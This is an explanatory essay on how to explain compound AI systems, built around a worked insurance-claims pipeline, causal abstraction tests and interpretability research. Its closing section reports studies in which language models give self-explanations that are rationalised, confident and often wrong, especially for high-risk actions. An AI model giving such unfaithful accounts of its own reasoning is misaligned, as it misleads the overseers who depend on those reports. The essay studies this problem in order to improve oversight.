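# Explaining large AI systems made of many models and tools

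## What composed AI systems are and what it means to explain one

A composed AI system is one whose behaviour comes from several models, tools and programs passing information to one another. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers is a small example. An insurer's claims software, with separate AI agents for coverage, fraud and payment, is a larger one. Researchers mostly use the term "compound AI system". *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, retrievers (programs that fetch relevant text) and external tools. The paper contrasts it with a model on its own, which is a statistical object, such as a network that predicts the next piece of a text.

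Most methods for explaining AI come from the study of single models, where the investigator asks which parts of one input led to one output. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that these methods assume a stable mapping from input to output, which does not hold for systems that plan, call tools and react to the results over many steps. A wrong answer from such a system may come from a model, but it may equally come from an outdated search result, a line of ordinary code, or two components that relied on the same wrong number.

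### Building blocks, and where a single model ends

*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) sorts the components into AI models, which predict, generate or classify; algorithms, the deterministic code that dispatches requests, checks outputs and merges results; and tools, such as databases, search indices and code interpreters. Control logic determines which component handles an input, what context that component receives and how the intermediate results are combined. Memory is another component. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), it is often only the text still inside a model's context window. It may also be a database that outlasts the run, so an answer can depend on something the system stored months earlier.

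The same model can perform quite differently depending on the system around it. When Google launched Gemini, it reported a score of 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. To get that score, Google sampled 32 worked answers from the model for each question and used the most common one if enough of them agreed, or a plain answer otherwise. Zaharia and colleagues note that Gemini scored 83.7% with an ordinary prompt containing five examples. The difference of about six points came from the prompting, the repeated calls and a little voting code.

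Cost is another reason to build this way. Gravara and colleagues found that a small model, cheap enough to run locally, solved 78% of a sample of school mathematics problems, while the rest needed models costing up to a hundred times more per query. A system can therefore save a good deal of money by trying the small model first and using a more expensive one only when necessary. Across their three case studies, composed configurations came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of a single large model's accuracy and cut cost by up to 71%. They also stress that the wiring alone doesn't determine a system's behaviour, because two systems with identical diagrams can differ in accuracy and cost if one uses a different model or a single different parameter value.

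A single neural network also has internal parts, so it is not obvious where a composed system begins. In *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) distinguish models from systems by how they are trained. If one training routine sets all the weights, and the parts exchange only representations that the network learned for itself, the result is one model. Their test case is the mixture of experts, a design in which only some sections of a network run on any given input. It is a model if the gate that selects those sections is trained together with them, but a compound system if an independent gate selects among eight separately trained models. Observers argued for some time over which of these GPT-4 was.

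The line between a composed system and a single model matters for explanation because separately built components pass each other things that a person can usually record, read and change, such as a search query, a paragraph or a sum of money. A single trained network has nothing so readily accessible inside it. Schiestle and Imbrie describe how this line moves as developers absorb whole systems into models. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo had separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions, and AlphaGo Zero merged them into one. Such a merger may well make the system more efficient, but it also removes a point where a person could have inspected the system.

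### Three forms

Zaharia and colleagues ask whether control logic should be written in ordinary code that calls a model or driven by a model. In a fixed pipeline, programmers set the sequence of steps in advance. Reid and colleagues call this a workflow, not an agent, even when every step uses a language model.

An agent with tools runs a model in a loop. The model's output specifies an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then produces the next action. A coding assistant works this way when it writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Its sequence of actions differs from run to run.

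In other systems, many agents choose which agents to work with. An orchestrator agent may split up a task and pick a specialist for each piece, or a swarm of agents may divide the work among themselves with no agent in charge. Reid and colleagues also describe a looser arrangement in which, for example, the personnel, finance and IT departments each run a long-lived agent. These agents start without a full picture of the network and find one another through discovery and negotiation protocols.

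An investigator's work differs greatly between these forms. With a fixed pipeline, the source code alone shows which component could have influenced which. With a single agent, the code lists only the available tools, so the investigator has to get the order of events from the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and outputs from one run. When agents pick their partners, the participants are also determined during the run, and their selection may itself need explaining.

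### From AI services to open agencies

The idea that advanced AI might arrive as an assembly of parts is older than the current systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of very capable AI as a collection of services, such as translation, image recognition, planning, and the development of new services, rather than as the usual single agent pursuing its own goals. He argued that a complex service can come from combining narrower providers, some of which only coordinate the others.

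Drexler notes in a footnote that a system can be transparent even if its components are opaque. He argues that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, whatever encoding it uses, so whoever controls the inputs limits what information can travel through the system. The pattern of calls between components can also help show what the system is doing, even if nobody understands the components. A system that organises food production would ordinarily call services for cooking and delivery, but Drexler suggests that a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

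Builders now often use a general language model for a narrow task, which weakens one of Drexler's premises. He expected a component to reliably lack abilities far from its task, as a vision system lacks the ability to prove theorems. But a language model that assesses insurance claims can probably also write code, so its limits have to come from what inputs it receives and what its outputs can affect.

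In a later essay that takes account of language models, Drexler described an "open agency model". Generative models produce varied proposals, critics help select among them, and task agents with schedules and budgets carry out the chosen steps, while independent monitoring guides revision. He says explicitly that these are roles and relationships, and that large general models could fill any or all of the roles. He argues that plans become interpretable in this arrangement because the component that produces a plan must pass it on in a form the next component can act on. This is a good reason to expect that a person could read the plan, though he adds caveats even there, but a much weaker reason to expect that the person would know why the model proposed it.

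His later series, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes compound systems as having become dominant, though he is also grading his own forecast there. Deployments give firmer evidence, although the example here relies on Allianz's own accounts. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Nemo, a system of seven agents for claims such as food spoiled in a power cut. A planner agent starts the work and a cyber agent oversees data security. Others check coverage, match the claim against the weather, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payout, and an audit agent reviews the process. *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that processing time in Australia for claims under AUD 500 fell from around seven days to less than one, with human oversight still in place.

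### One wrong payout

A simpler claims system might have five kinds of part. A reader model turns documents into fields such as date, cause and amount. A retriever finds the policy clauses relevant to the claim. Two assessor models, working separately, each propose a payout. A checker model reviews the proposals and either approves the claim or returns it to the assessors. Once the checker approves a claim, a payment tool sends the lower of the two sums. A short control program passes the claim from part to part and saves every intermediate result in a case file, so the system is a fixed pipeline with one loop. It uses four of the eight recurring design patterns catalogued by Gravara and colleagues: Retriever, Aggregator (models running in parallel, with code to merge their outputs), Verifier and Tool Executor.

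A policyholder files a claim for a kitchen floor ruined by a burst pipe. The plumber's handwritten invoice is for $1,450 and the policy has a $250 deductible, so the correct payout is $1,200, but the system pays $3,900.

| Part | Receives | Produces | In this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader model | Claim form, invoice | Fields | Amount: 4,150 (the invoice has 1,450) |
| Retriever | Fields | Policy clauses | The right clauses, including the $250 deduction |
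| Assessor A | Fields, clauses | Proposed payout | $3,900 |
| Assessor B | Fields, clauses | Proposed payout | $3,900 |
| Checker model | Fields, clauses, both proposals | Approval or return | Approval |
| Payment tool | Approved sum | Bank transfer | $3,900 |

The parts that come after the reader all handle their input correctly. The checker never receives the invoice, so it has nothing to compare the amount against. Reid and colleagues describe the same kind of cascade at an invented manufacturer, where a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K and a procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000.

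### What counts as an explanation

An explanation of the payout says why it happened in a way that lets people predict what would have happened under stated changes. For example, one explanation is that the reader put 4,150 in the amount field, both assessors worked from that field, and the checker had no access to the invoice. This implies that a correct field would have led to a payout of $1,200, and that a third assessor working from the same field would have proposed $3,900 like the others. Either prediction could be false. An engineer can test the first with an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of the system to see what else changes. In this case, the engineer would correct the field, rerun the later steps, and check the new payout.

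The case file is a log, which gives the order of events but doesn't show which of them mattered, so it can't serve as the explanation. This one records two matching proposals followed by an approval, but nobody can tell from it whether the checker would have returned the claim if the proposals had differed. Investigators often lack even such a log. Zhu and colleagues report that few deployed systems keep detailed records of intermediate states and of messages between agents.

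A summary shortens the log to "burst-pipe claim approved at $3,900 after two assessments agreed". This is accurate, but a reader will take the agreement as evidence that the assessments are correct, even though both relied on the same misreading.

A justification gives reasons to think the outcome is right. Suppose the checker attaches a note to its approval saying that the policy covers burst pipes, the proposals match, and the sum is under the limit. These are good reasons, but they may have had little to do with the approval, because the same checker might pass any claim in which the two proposals match. An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the behaviour. Zhu and colleagues, citing work by Wang and colleagues from 2022, warn that a language model's reasoning can be persuasive without being faithful.

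A performance score is also different from an explanation. If 98% of a system's payouts are correct, a person can reasonably expect the next one to be correct, but the score doesn't show what would make accuracy fall or why a particular claim was among the 2% the system got wrong.

There is some disagreement about how to judge explanations. Zhu and colleagues would judge them by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, rather than by how accurately they describe model internals. This standard is in tension with their own warning, because an unfaithful explanation can be useful for months while conditions stay the same. For example, "The assessments agreed, so the sum is right" fits nearly every ordinary insurance claim, but it could stop working if the insurer starts accepting phone photographs of invoices and reading errors multiply. Requiring explanations to predict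 what happens under stated changes removes most of this tension, because an explanation that keeps passing such tests is probably right about some part of the mechanism, even if it leaves out every weight in the network.

### Three levels and three people asking

A component-level explanation accounts for one part's output given its input, such as why the reader turned a handwritten 1,450 into 4,150. A composition-level explanation accounts for how the connections between parts shaped the result. In this case, both assessors relied on the same field. A whole-system explanation describes what the system does without mentioning its parts, for instance that it tends to overpay claims with handwritten invoices. Such a description can replace the more detailed explanations under conditions that researchers can state exactly.

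The useful level depends on who is asking. A developer wants to know what to change so that the system handles the next handwritten invoice correctly. The developer has at least two options, a better reader or a checker that also receives the invoice, and can test each on the stored claim. If both work, it is a little misleading to speak of "the" cause of the error, since either change would have prevented it.

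An auditor asks whether the insurer's controls were what the insurer claimed. Suppose the insurer told its regulator that two independent assessments precede every payment. The log shows two assessments, but the auditor also needs to know whether a single upstream error could affect both. In this system it could, so the insurer followed its procedure without providing the protection it had promised.

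An overseer is the person responsible for noticing when a system goes wrong and able to intervene. The overseer needs to know whether the same thing is happening to other claims now, and whether to stop payments. How the reader came to transpose two digits hardly matters at that point. It would help far more to learn that the error affects only handwritten invoices and that holding those back would stop the losses while the rest go through, though an overseer needs more than a correct diagnosis to act on it. There is also a risk that the overseer will trust a poor explanation. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Han and colleagues in which laypeople's trust depended on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while domain experts' trust depended on how well it fitted what they already knew. An experienced claims manager may accept "two assessors agreed" rather quickly, because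 it would be a good reason in an office where human assessors each read the invoice themselves.

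## Levels of description and when a simpler one is faithful

A developer, an auditor and an overseer may each want a different explanation of the same wrong payout. People often say these explanations are at different levels, but researchers use "level" in at least four senses, and the division into components, composition and whole system fits only one of them. Distinguishing these senses makes it easier to say when a description of the whole system can replace a description of its parts.

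### Four meanings of "level"

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels for analysing any machine that processes information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe them as the computational level (what problem the machine solves, and why), the algorithmic level (what procedure it uses, on what representations) and the implementation level (how hardware carries out the procedure). All three describe the same object. The insurer's reader model, for example, turns documents into fields, uses some learned procedure to do so, and runs as matrix multiplications on a chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that engineers know essentially everything about a network's multiplications but may still not know its procedure.

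In his work on neuroscience, the philosopher Carl Craver described levels of mechanism, in which working parts are at a lower level than the whole they make up. A receptor is at a lower level than the synapse it helps to strengthen, and the synapse is at a lower level than the brain region that uses it to store a map of a place. These levels apply only within one mechanism. The reader model is a level below the claims system, but whether it is at the same level as a synapse has no answer.

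The philosopher of information Luciano Floridi defines a level of abstraction as a choice of observables, meaning the things an investigator will record and the values each can take. A wine taster records aroma and acidity, while a buyer records the producer, vintage and price, and both describe the whole bottle. An insurer's fraud team might record who claims and how often, while its finance department might record only the amounts paid out.

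People also use "level" for the amount of detail a reader gets, as when an engineer gets forty pages and a board member gets one. The two documents may give the same account at different lengths, and shortening a wrong account doesn't correct it.

The component, composition and whole-system levels are levels of mechanism. Composition fits slightly awkwardly, because it is the arrangement that joins parts into a whole and is not itself a part or a whole. After choosing one of these levels, an investigator still has to decide which observables to record, and can ask Marr's questions about a single component or the entire system.

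Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that safety requires knowledge of how a system's parts work together. In their view, much research on explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, where each method answers one kind of question for one kind of user, such as which features influenced a classification or what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision. Even a large collection of such answers doesn't show how the system will respond to unfamiliar inputs. They recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by breaking the activity into sub-functions, finding the parts that perform them, and working out how the parts produce the behaviour together. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when it had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Highlighting the label as important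 doesn't explain why the model relied on it. Researchers later found units inside CLIP that respond to both images and text, which let them explain the mistake and predict others like it.

Unlike CLIP, which is a single network, a composed system already has named parts and a wiring diagram, but a component's function in the running system can differ from its name. If the insurer's checker approves every claim in which the two proposals match, it functions as a comparison of two numbers. An explanation that treats it as a check on accuracy will be wrong even if the diagram is correct.

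### Near-decomposability

Separate levels are useful mainly when one part can be explained without explaining all the others. Herbert Simon argued in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity* that this is possible in many complex systems because they are nearly decomposable, which means that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. He imagined a building with good insulation between the rooms and only thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, but the whole building takes days. Over a few hours, an observer can study one room and ignore the rest. Over several days, the other rooms matter, but only through their overall temperature, so the observer can still ignore the individual cubicles.

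The claims system looks nearly decomposable. The reader performs a huge number of operations on each invoice but passes on only a handful of fields. An investigator needs those fields, but not the operations, to explain what an assessor did. The connection is still important, even though so little information crosses it. In the burst-pipe claim, one wrong number passed on by the reader raised the payout by $2,700.

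Some systems don't have this structure, or lose it. Agents may exchange messages so often that nobody can describe one agent's work without the replies it received, so the boundary between them in the diagram is of little help. The effects of a weak connection may also build up over time, like heat passing through the walls. If the insurer stores approved claims as examples for later assessments, each claim has a tiny effect, but after a year the assessors may be repeating many old errors. Parts may also be linked without exchanging messages. If both assessors run on the same language model, they will tend to make the same mistakes. In cases like these, studying the parts separately may miss some of the whole system's behavior.

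### Two causal models and a map

Near-decomposability gives reason to expect that a simpler description exists. Researchers test a particular description using causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one in which matching interventions have matching effects. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value.

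Simplifications that look harmless can fail this test. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. Researchers once treated the total as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with diets that changed it gave conflicting results. The paper cites a consensus that LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so a model that includes only total cholesterol can't predict what a diet will do.

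For the claims system, the definition calls for four ingredients:

1. A detailed model, L, whose variables are the contents of the case file: the fields, the clauses, the two proposals, the checker's decision and the bank transfer.
2. A simple model, H, with only damage, coverage and payout. If the policy covers the damage, the payout is the damage minus the deductible. Otherwise it is zero.
3. A map τ (tau) from states of L to states of H. It takes damage from the amount field, coverage from the clauses and payout from the transfer, and it drops the proposals and the checker's decision.
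4. A map ω (omega) from interventions on L to interventions on H. Writing 1,450 in the amount field, for instance, corresponds to setting damage to $1,450.

The requirement, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state it in slightly different notation, is that for every intervention i in the chosen set

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

where Run gives the values that all the variables take once the intervention is in place. On the left, someone intervenes in the detailed system, lets it run and translates the result into simple terms. On the right, someone translates the intervention first and then runs the simple model. Both routes have to end in the same place. In the burst-pipe claim, correcting the amount field should lead to a transfer of $1,200, and the simple model also gives $1,200 for damage of $1,450. Rubenstein and colleagues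 compare probability distributions instead of single results, which suits language models because they may answer differently from one run to the next.

The explanation is incomplete without the map τ, which sets "damage" in H to whatever the reader wrote in the amount field. If τ took the damage from the plumber's invoice instead, H would have predicted a payout of $1,200 for the original claim, but the system paid $3,900. So "the payout depends only on damage and coverage" is true under the first map but not the second, and a person who isn't told which map applies will probably assume the second.

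Whether a simpler model is faithful depends just as much on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe an election with 99 voters and a campaign that can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. A simpler model replaces the voters with three groups of 33, with the members of each group responding to the advertisements in the same way, and keeps only each group's vote total and the winner. This works if running advertisements is the only possible intervention. But if someone could change one voter's vote, it isn't clear what the matching change would be in the simpler model, which has no individual voters.

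Beckers and Halpern also consider exact transformation, the definition used by Rubenstein and colleagues, too permissive. Under this definition, a convenient distribution of inputs can hide real differences. For example, if every policy in a sample had a $250 deductible, a model that always subtracted 250 would look correct. The definition also lets the investigator choose ω separately from τ, so an odd pairing of interventions can hide differences too. In their stricter definitions, τ determines ω. Constructive abstraction, the version they expect to be most useful, also assigns each simple variable its own group of detailed variables, with no overlap between groups. This gives each simple variable a location in the detailed model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact transformation does not. The map for the claims system is constructive, since an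 engineer can open the case file and find the field that holds the damage.

Few simple models of real systems will satisfy the equation every time, and Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, extended the theory to approximate agreement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit as faithful if the interpretation's output stays within a chosen distance of the circuit's. The paper adds that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Likewise, the complete case file and code would be a perfectly faithful account of the claims system, but would not reduce how much an overseer has to read.

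### An exchange test on the claims system

An engineer could write any number in the amount field, but researchers who study neural networks usually restrict themselves to values that real inputs produce. They run the network on two inputs, insert an intermediate value from one run into the other, and look at the output. This procedure, called an interchange intervention, also works on a pipeline.

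Suppose the engineer starts with three burst-pipe claims. The first, for the kitchen floor, has a recorded amount of 4,150 and a $250 deductible. The second, for a stained ceiling, has a recorded amount of 900 and a $100 deductible. The third, for a ruined carpet, has a recorded amount of 6,000, but its policy excludes burst pipes.

| Claim to rerun | Value inserted from another claim | Payout that H predicts | Payout from the system |
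|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen floor | Ceiling's amount, 900 | $650 | $650 |
| Kitchen floor | Ceiling's clauses, with a $100 deductible | $4,050 | $4,050 |
| Kitchen floor | Carpet's clauses, which exclude burst pipes | $0 | $0 |
| Stained ceiling | Carpet's amount, 6,000 | $5,900 | $2,400 |

The engineer makes 100 such exchanges over a larger set of claims, and the system pays the predicted sum in 92 of them. This is decent evidence that, for claims of this kind, someone predicting payouts can mostly ignore the assessors and the checker. Because each exchange changes only the amount, it is better evidence than 92 correct predictions on untouched claims would be. In untouched claims, a large amount might go together with, say, a long invoice, and nobody could tell which of the two the system was responding to.

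The figure is uncertain. If the engineer drew the pairs at random and independently, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. Some exchanges also test very little. When a policy excludes burst pipes, the predicted payout is zero whatever the amount, so a system that ignored amounts would still pass these exchanges. If 60 of the 100 exchanges left the predicted payout unchanged and the system passed all of those, it passed only 32 of the 40 where a change was predicted, or 80%.

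The eight failures deserve more attention than the average. In the ceiling claim, the assessors seem to have found $6,000 implausible for a stain and proposed less. If all eight failures were of this type, and only ten exchanges combined a large amount with minor damage, then H was wrong in eight of those ten and right in the other 90. The engineer could add a variable for whether the amount is plausible, or keep H as it is. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar choice and suggest that a simpler model with some errors may explain more than an exact one, for instance because simple procedures tend to predict better in other cases, or because the departures are mistakes by the system. That defence would work if the failures came from an occasional fault in the payment tool, but it is weak here because the assessors were responding sensibly to something H leaves out.

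These tests don't measure how well the system reads invoices. The exchange replaces the reader's output, so every test begins after the point where the burst-pipe claim went wrong. A system could match in 100 tests out of 100 and still misread every handwritten invoice it receives.

The test also covers only a limited range of values. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proves that an abstraction that holds for all interchange interventions amounts to a constructive abstraction restricted to the states those interventions can produce. If no claim in the set had an amount above $20,000, the insurer can learn little from the result about a house fire. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) uses the term "abstraction context" for the interventions and environments over which someone evaluates an abstraction. The engineer's finding should include its context, for example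 "92% on exchanges of amounts and clauses between burst-pipe claims under $20,000", because an overseer otherwise can't tell when the simple model has stopped applying.

### When the map can make anything fit

Choosing the map is harder inside a neural network than in the claims system, because the network has no labels like the one on the amount field. Geiger and colleagues explain the difficulty with a task in which a system sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs either both match or both differ. A natural procedure compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. The paper gives a hand-built network of thirteen variables for which this procedure is a constructive abstraction. Two of the network's units hold equal values exactly when the objects in the first pair match, so the map only has to check whether those units are equal.

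Networks that learn the task from examples are less neatly organized. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on one trained network found no groups of individual units corresponding to the two comparisons. The researchers found the comparisons only after rotating the space of a layer's activations, which means replacing the units with weighted mixtures of units. A rotation is a modest change, but if investigators may transform a network's variables before matching them to a procedure, someone has to decide how much transformation to allow.

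Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map from a network's states to an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. Two of these assumptions largely explain the result. The first is that no layer loses information about the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover the whole input from any layer and compute any of the algorithm's variables from it. The second is that each layer has some state that produces each possible output, so the map can find a state that leads to the same answer as the algorithm. In effect the map then carries out the algorithm, so a network can pass the test without using the algorithm itself.

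In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to continue sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. They compared the models with a simple algorithm based on the order of the names. With flexible non-linear maps, the results of the exchanges matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time on untrained models with random weights. The maps also fitted trained models that were too small to do the task.

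One reply is that this is overfitting. Sutter and colleagues say their theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on different names, accuracy was low. But their learned maps worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set can miss this failure. The test cases have to differ from the training cases in a way that the supposed algorithm would ignore, such as using new names.

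Geiger and colleagues are instead willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they deny that every such match explains the network. People want explanations because they have seen only a sample of a system's behaviour and need to know what it will do in other situations, including after further training. A map that has little to do with how the network itself works doesn't help them predict this. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables located with linear maps, the class that includes rotations, did help predict how models would handle altered versions of a task. This seems the better reply, and it fits an account of explanation based on predicting the effects of changes. However, it means that investigators learn how good an explanation is gradually, not from a single score.

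The simplest remedy would be to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that, in the largest Pythia model they tested, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's real ability fairly closely during training, while the most flexible map scored near 100% throughout. They considered this suggestive but could not give a formal reason to prefer linear maps.

Later work casts doubt on the remedy. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. This can happen when one direction in the network's activations separates the inputs by some property and an unrelated direction changes the output. A map that links the two directions makes the property appear to control the output. As a rough analogy, suppose the case file in the claims system includes a postcode that no component uses. If a testing program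 looked up the postcode and changed the amount field to match, payouts would follow the postcode, but only because the testing program linked them.

One of their cases was a plausible hypothesis from an existing benchmark, that a language model adding two-digit numbers keeps track of whether to carry a one. The researchers found a two-dimensional part of a layer in Llama 3.1 8B where exchanges could change the tens digit as the hypothesis predicts. When they removed that part, accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. The model could evidently add without the feature. This doesn't quite prove that the model normally ignores the feature, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, as the researchers acknowledge. But removal is an easy additional check, and a high score on exchanges can't replace it.

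This objection barely applies to a composed system if the engineer fixes the map in advance, as with "damage is the amount field", because a score of 92% then can't come from a clever choice of map. It applies fully to explanations of what happens inside the reader model, and partly when components exchange ordinary prose.

### Agents that pass prose to one another

Several recent papers on language-model agents use parts of this method, but none of those below tests a simple model of a whole pipeline as the equation requires. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) comes closest for a single component. A language model receives an input, writes an intermediate structure such as a checklist or a rubric, and then writes a decision. The researchers edit the checklist, leave the input unchanged, and see whether the decision changes. They chose tasks in which each edit implies one specific new decision,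 so they can compare the result with a definite prediction, as in the exchanges between claims. A model can fail by ignoring its checklist and deciding directly from the input. The insurer's assessors can't bypass the amount field in this way because they never see the invoice. If they saw the invoice, they could catch the reader's errors, but the amount field would no longer fully account for their proposals.

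*Project Ariadne* (2026) intervenes on an agent's reasoning by replacing one step with a thought that contradicts it, then letting the agent continue to a new answer. A changed answer suggests that the step mattered, but the answer might have changed anyway because the later steps are sampled again. Rerunning the agent from the same point without the edit would show how often that happens. The method also has no simple model to predict what the new answer should be, so it can show that an answer depends on a step, but not how.

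*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) looks for cause and effect between the modules of an agent system. Its method, CausalCompose, treats each action a module takes as though it were an intervention, records what changes in that module and what it sends out, and looks for responses elsewhere that recur with the same direction and delay. This needs only the traces of ordinary runs, but whatever prompts a module's action may also affect the other modules. If two agents both react to the same alert, one slightly later than the other, the pattern will recur reliably even though neither influenced the other. Overriding one agent's action and watching the other would show whether the first influences the second.

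For systems of this kind, the map τ is harder to write down because the messages are sentences. "Approved", "looks fine to me" and "no objection, go ahead" should probably all count as the same value. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) introduces a variable for the meaning of an action, reasons about how that variable would change, and then translates the result back into actions that fit. An expert can define the variable, and the method needs no access to the model's internals. In a large system, though, another language model will often have to sort the messages by meaning. If its instructions are loose enough, it can assign the expected meaning to almost any message, and the simple model will then appear to fit for much the same reason that flexible maps fitted Sutter and colleagues' untrained networks. An investigator can guard against this by writing the sorting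 rules before making any exchanges, and by having people who don't know the prediction sort a sample of the messages.

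## Explaining a single component

The simple model of the claims system takes the amount field as given, so it doesn't explain why the reader model wrote 4,150 when the invoice had 1,450. An engineer can look for the answer inside the reader model, in what it writes about its own reasoning, or at its interface (what it receives and sends on).

### Looking inside the model

Researchers who study a model's internals look for features, which are patterns of activity that represent something, such as a country or a sum of money. They also look for circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a step of the computation. For evidence, they examine the model's activations and observe what happens when they change them.

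Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting earlier work by Harding, set three conditions for saying that a pattern represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model perform worse. The pattern must also be capable of being wrong, so that inserting it during an unrelated input should make the model mistake one thing for another. If an engineer found a pattern in the reader for "the first digit is 4", inserting it while the reader processed an invoice for $1,450 should make the reader write a 4 first.

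In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it writes them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how changes in the model's activations affect its later outputs, averaged over many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table of such rates of change.) They call the representations it identifies the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that these representations lie in a band of intermediate layers.

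The team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Removing these representations, and not only reading them, gives good evidence that the model uses them. But fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly don't involve the J-space, so reading it misses much of what the model does. Copying a number from an invoice may well be similarly automatic, in which case the J-space might contain no sign of the reader's mistake.

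A good explanation of a component's internals can help an engineer predict how it will behave on inputs unlike any they have tried. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. If the steps match, the engineer has more reason to expect the explanation to hold for new inputs.

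This kind of explanation usually takes the most work per component. It requires access to the model's activations, which an insurer that rents a model over the internet often doesn't have, and the insurer would need to recheck the findings whenever the provider updated the model. If both assessors run on one model, a single study could cover both, though their instructions may differ enough to need separate checks. The amount of work also depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who wants guarantees about it.

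### What the model writes about itself

Having a model explain its own answer requires only some extra text. The model can write a chain of thought before it answers, or explain the answer afterwards when asked. If the explanation is true, a person can predict which changes to the input would change the answer.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests a model's explanations of its own answers by having people or other models predict how it will answer altered questions, first without the explanation and then with it. A gain in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped, and a loss means that it misled them.

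Studies of this kind have conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations helped another model make such predictions for every model evaluated, and that they held information an outside observer could not get. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no gain for two Qwen models, whichever of five other models made the predictions. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The results may differ because the first study used structured cases such as heart-disease records, while the second used mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts. Someone investigating a failure is usually closer to the second situation.

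*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the explanations, beliefs and actions of language models interacting with one another. Six fairly small or inexpensive models from 2025 played Texas Hold'em poker against each other and five programs with fixed styles of play, in 50 matches of 30 hands. Before each action, a model wrote a short rationale and a structured record of what it was relying on. After each hand, it updated numerical ratings of its opponents on traits such as aggressiveness, and the study treated these ratings as its beliefs. Language models then audited each explanation against the action and against calculated quantities such as the chance of winning. A program with fixed rules made a separate audit.

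The language-model auditors classified 43% of the explanations across 2,427 decisions as rationalised, meaning they contradicted the facts, gave implausible reasons or left out relevant beliefs. The rate roughly doubled once there were shared cards on the table.

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to language models | Rationalised, according to fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
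| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

The auditing models' estimate of the rate was 77% for high-risk actions and 38% for the rest, so the explanations were worse for the actions where an overseer would most want to rely on them.

These figures don't quite measure faithfulness, meaning whether a stated reason matches what produced the behaviour, because nobody looked inside the models. A model could fail the audit by misjudging a weak hand and honestly reporting that it was strong, or pass by giving a sensible reason that had no influence on its play.

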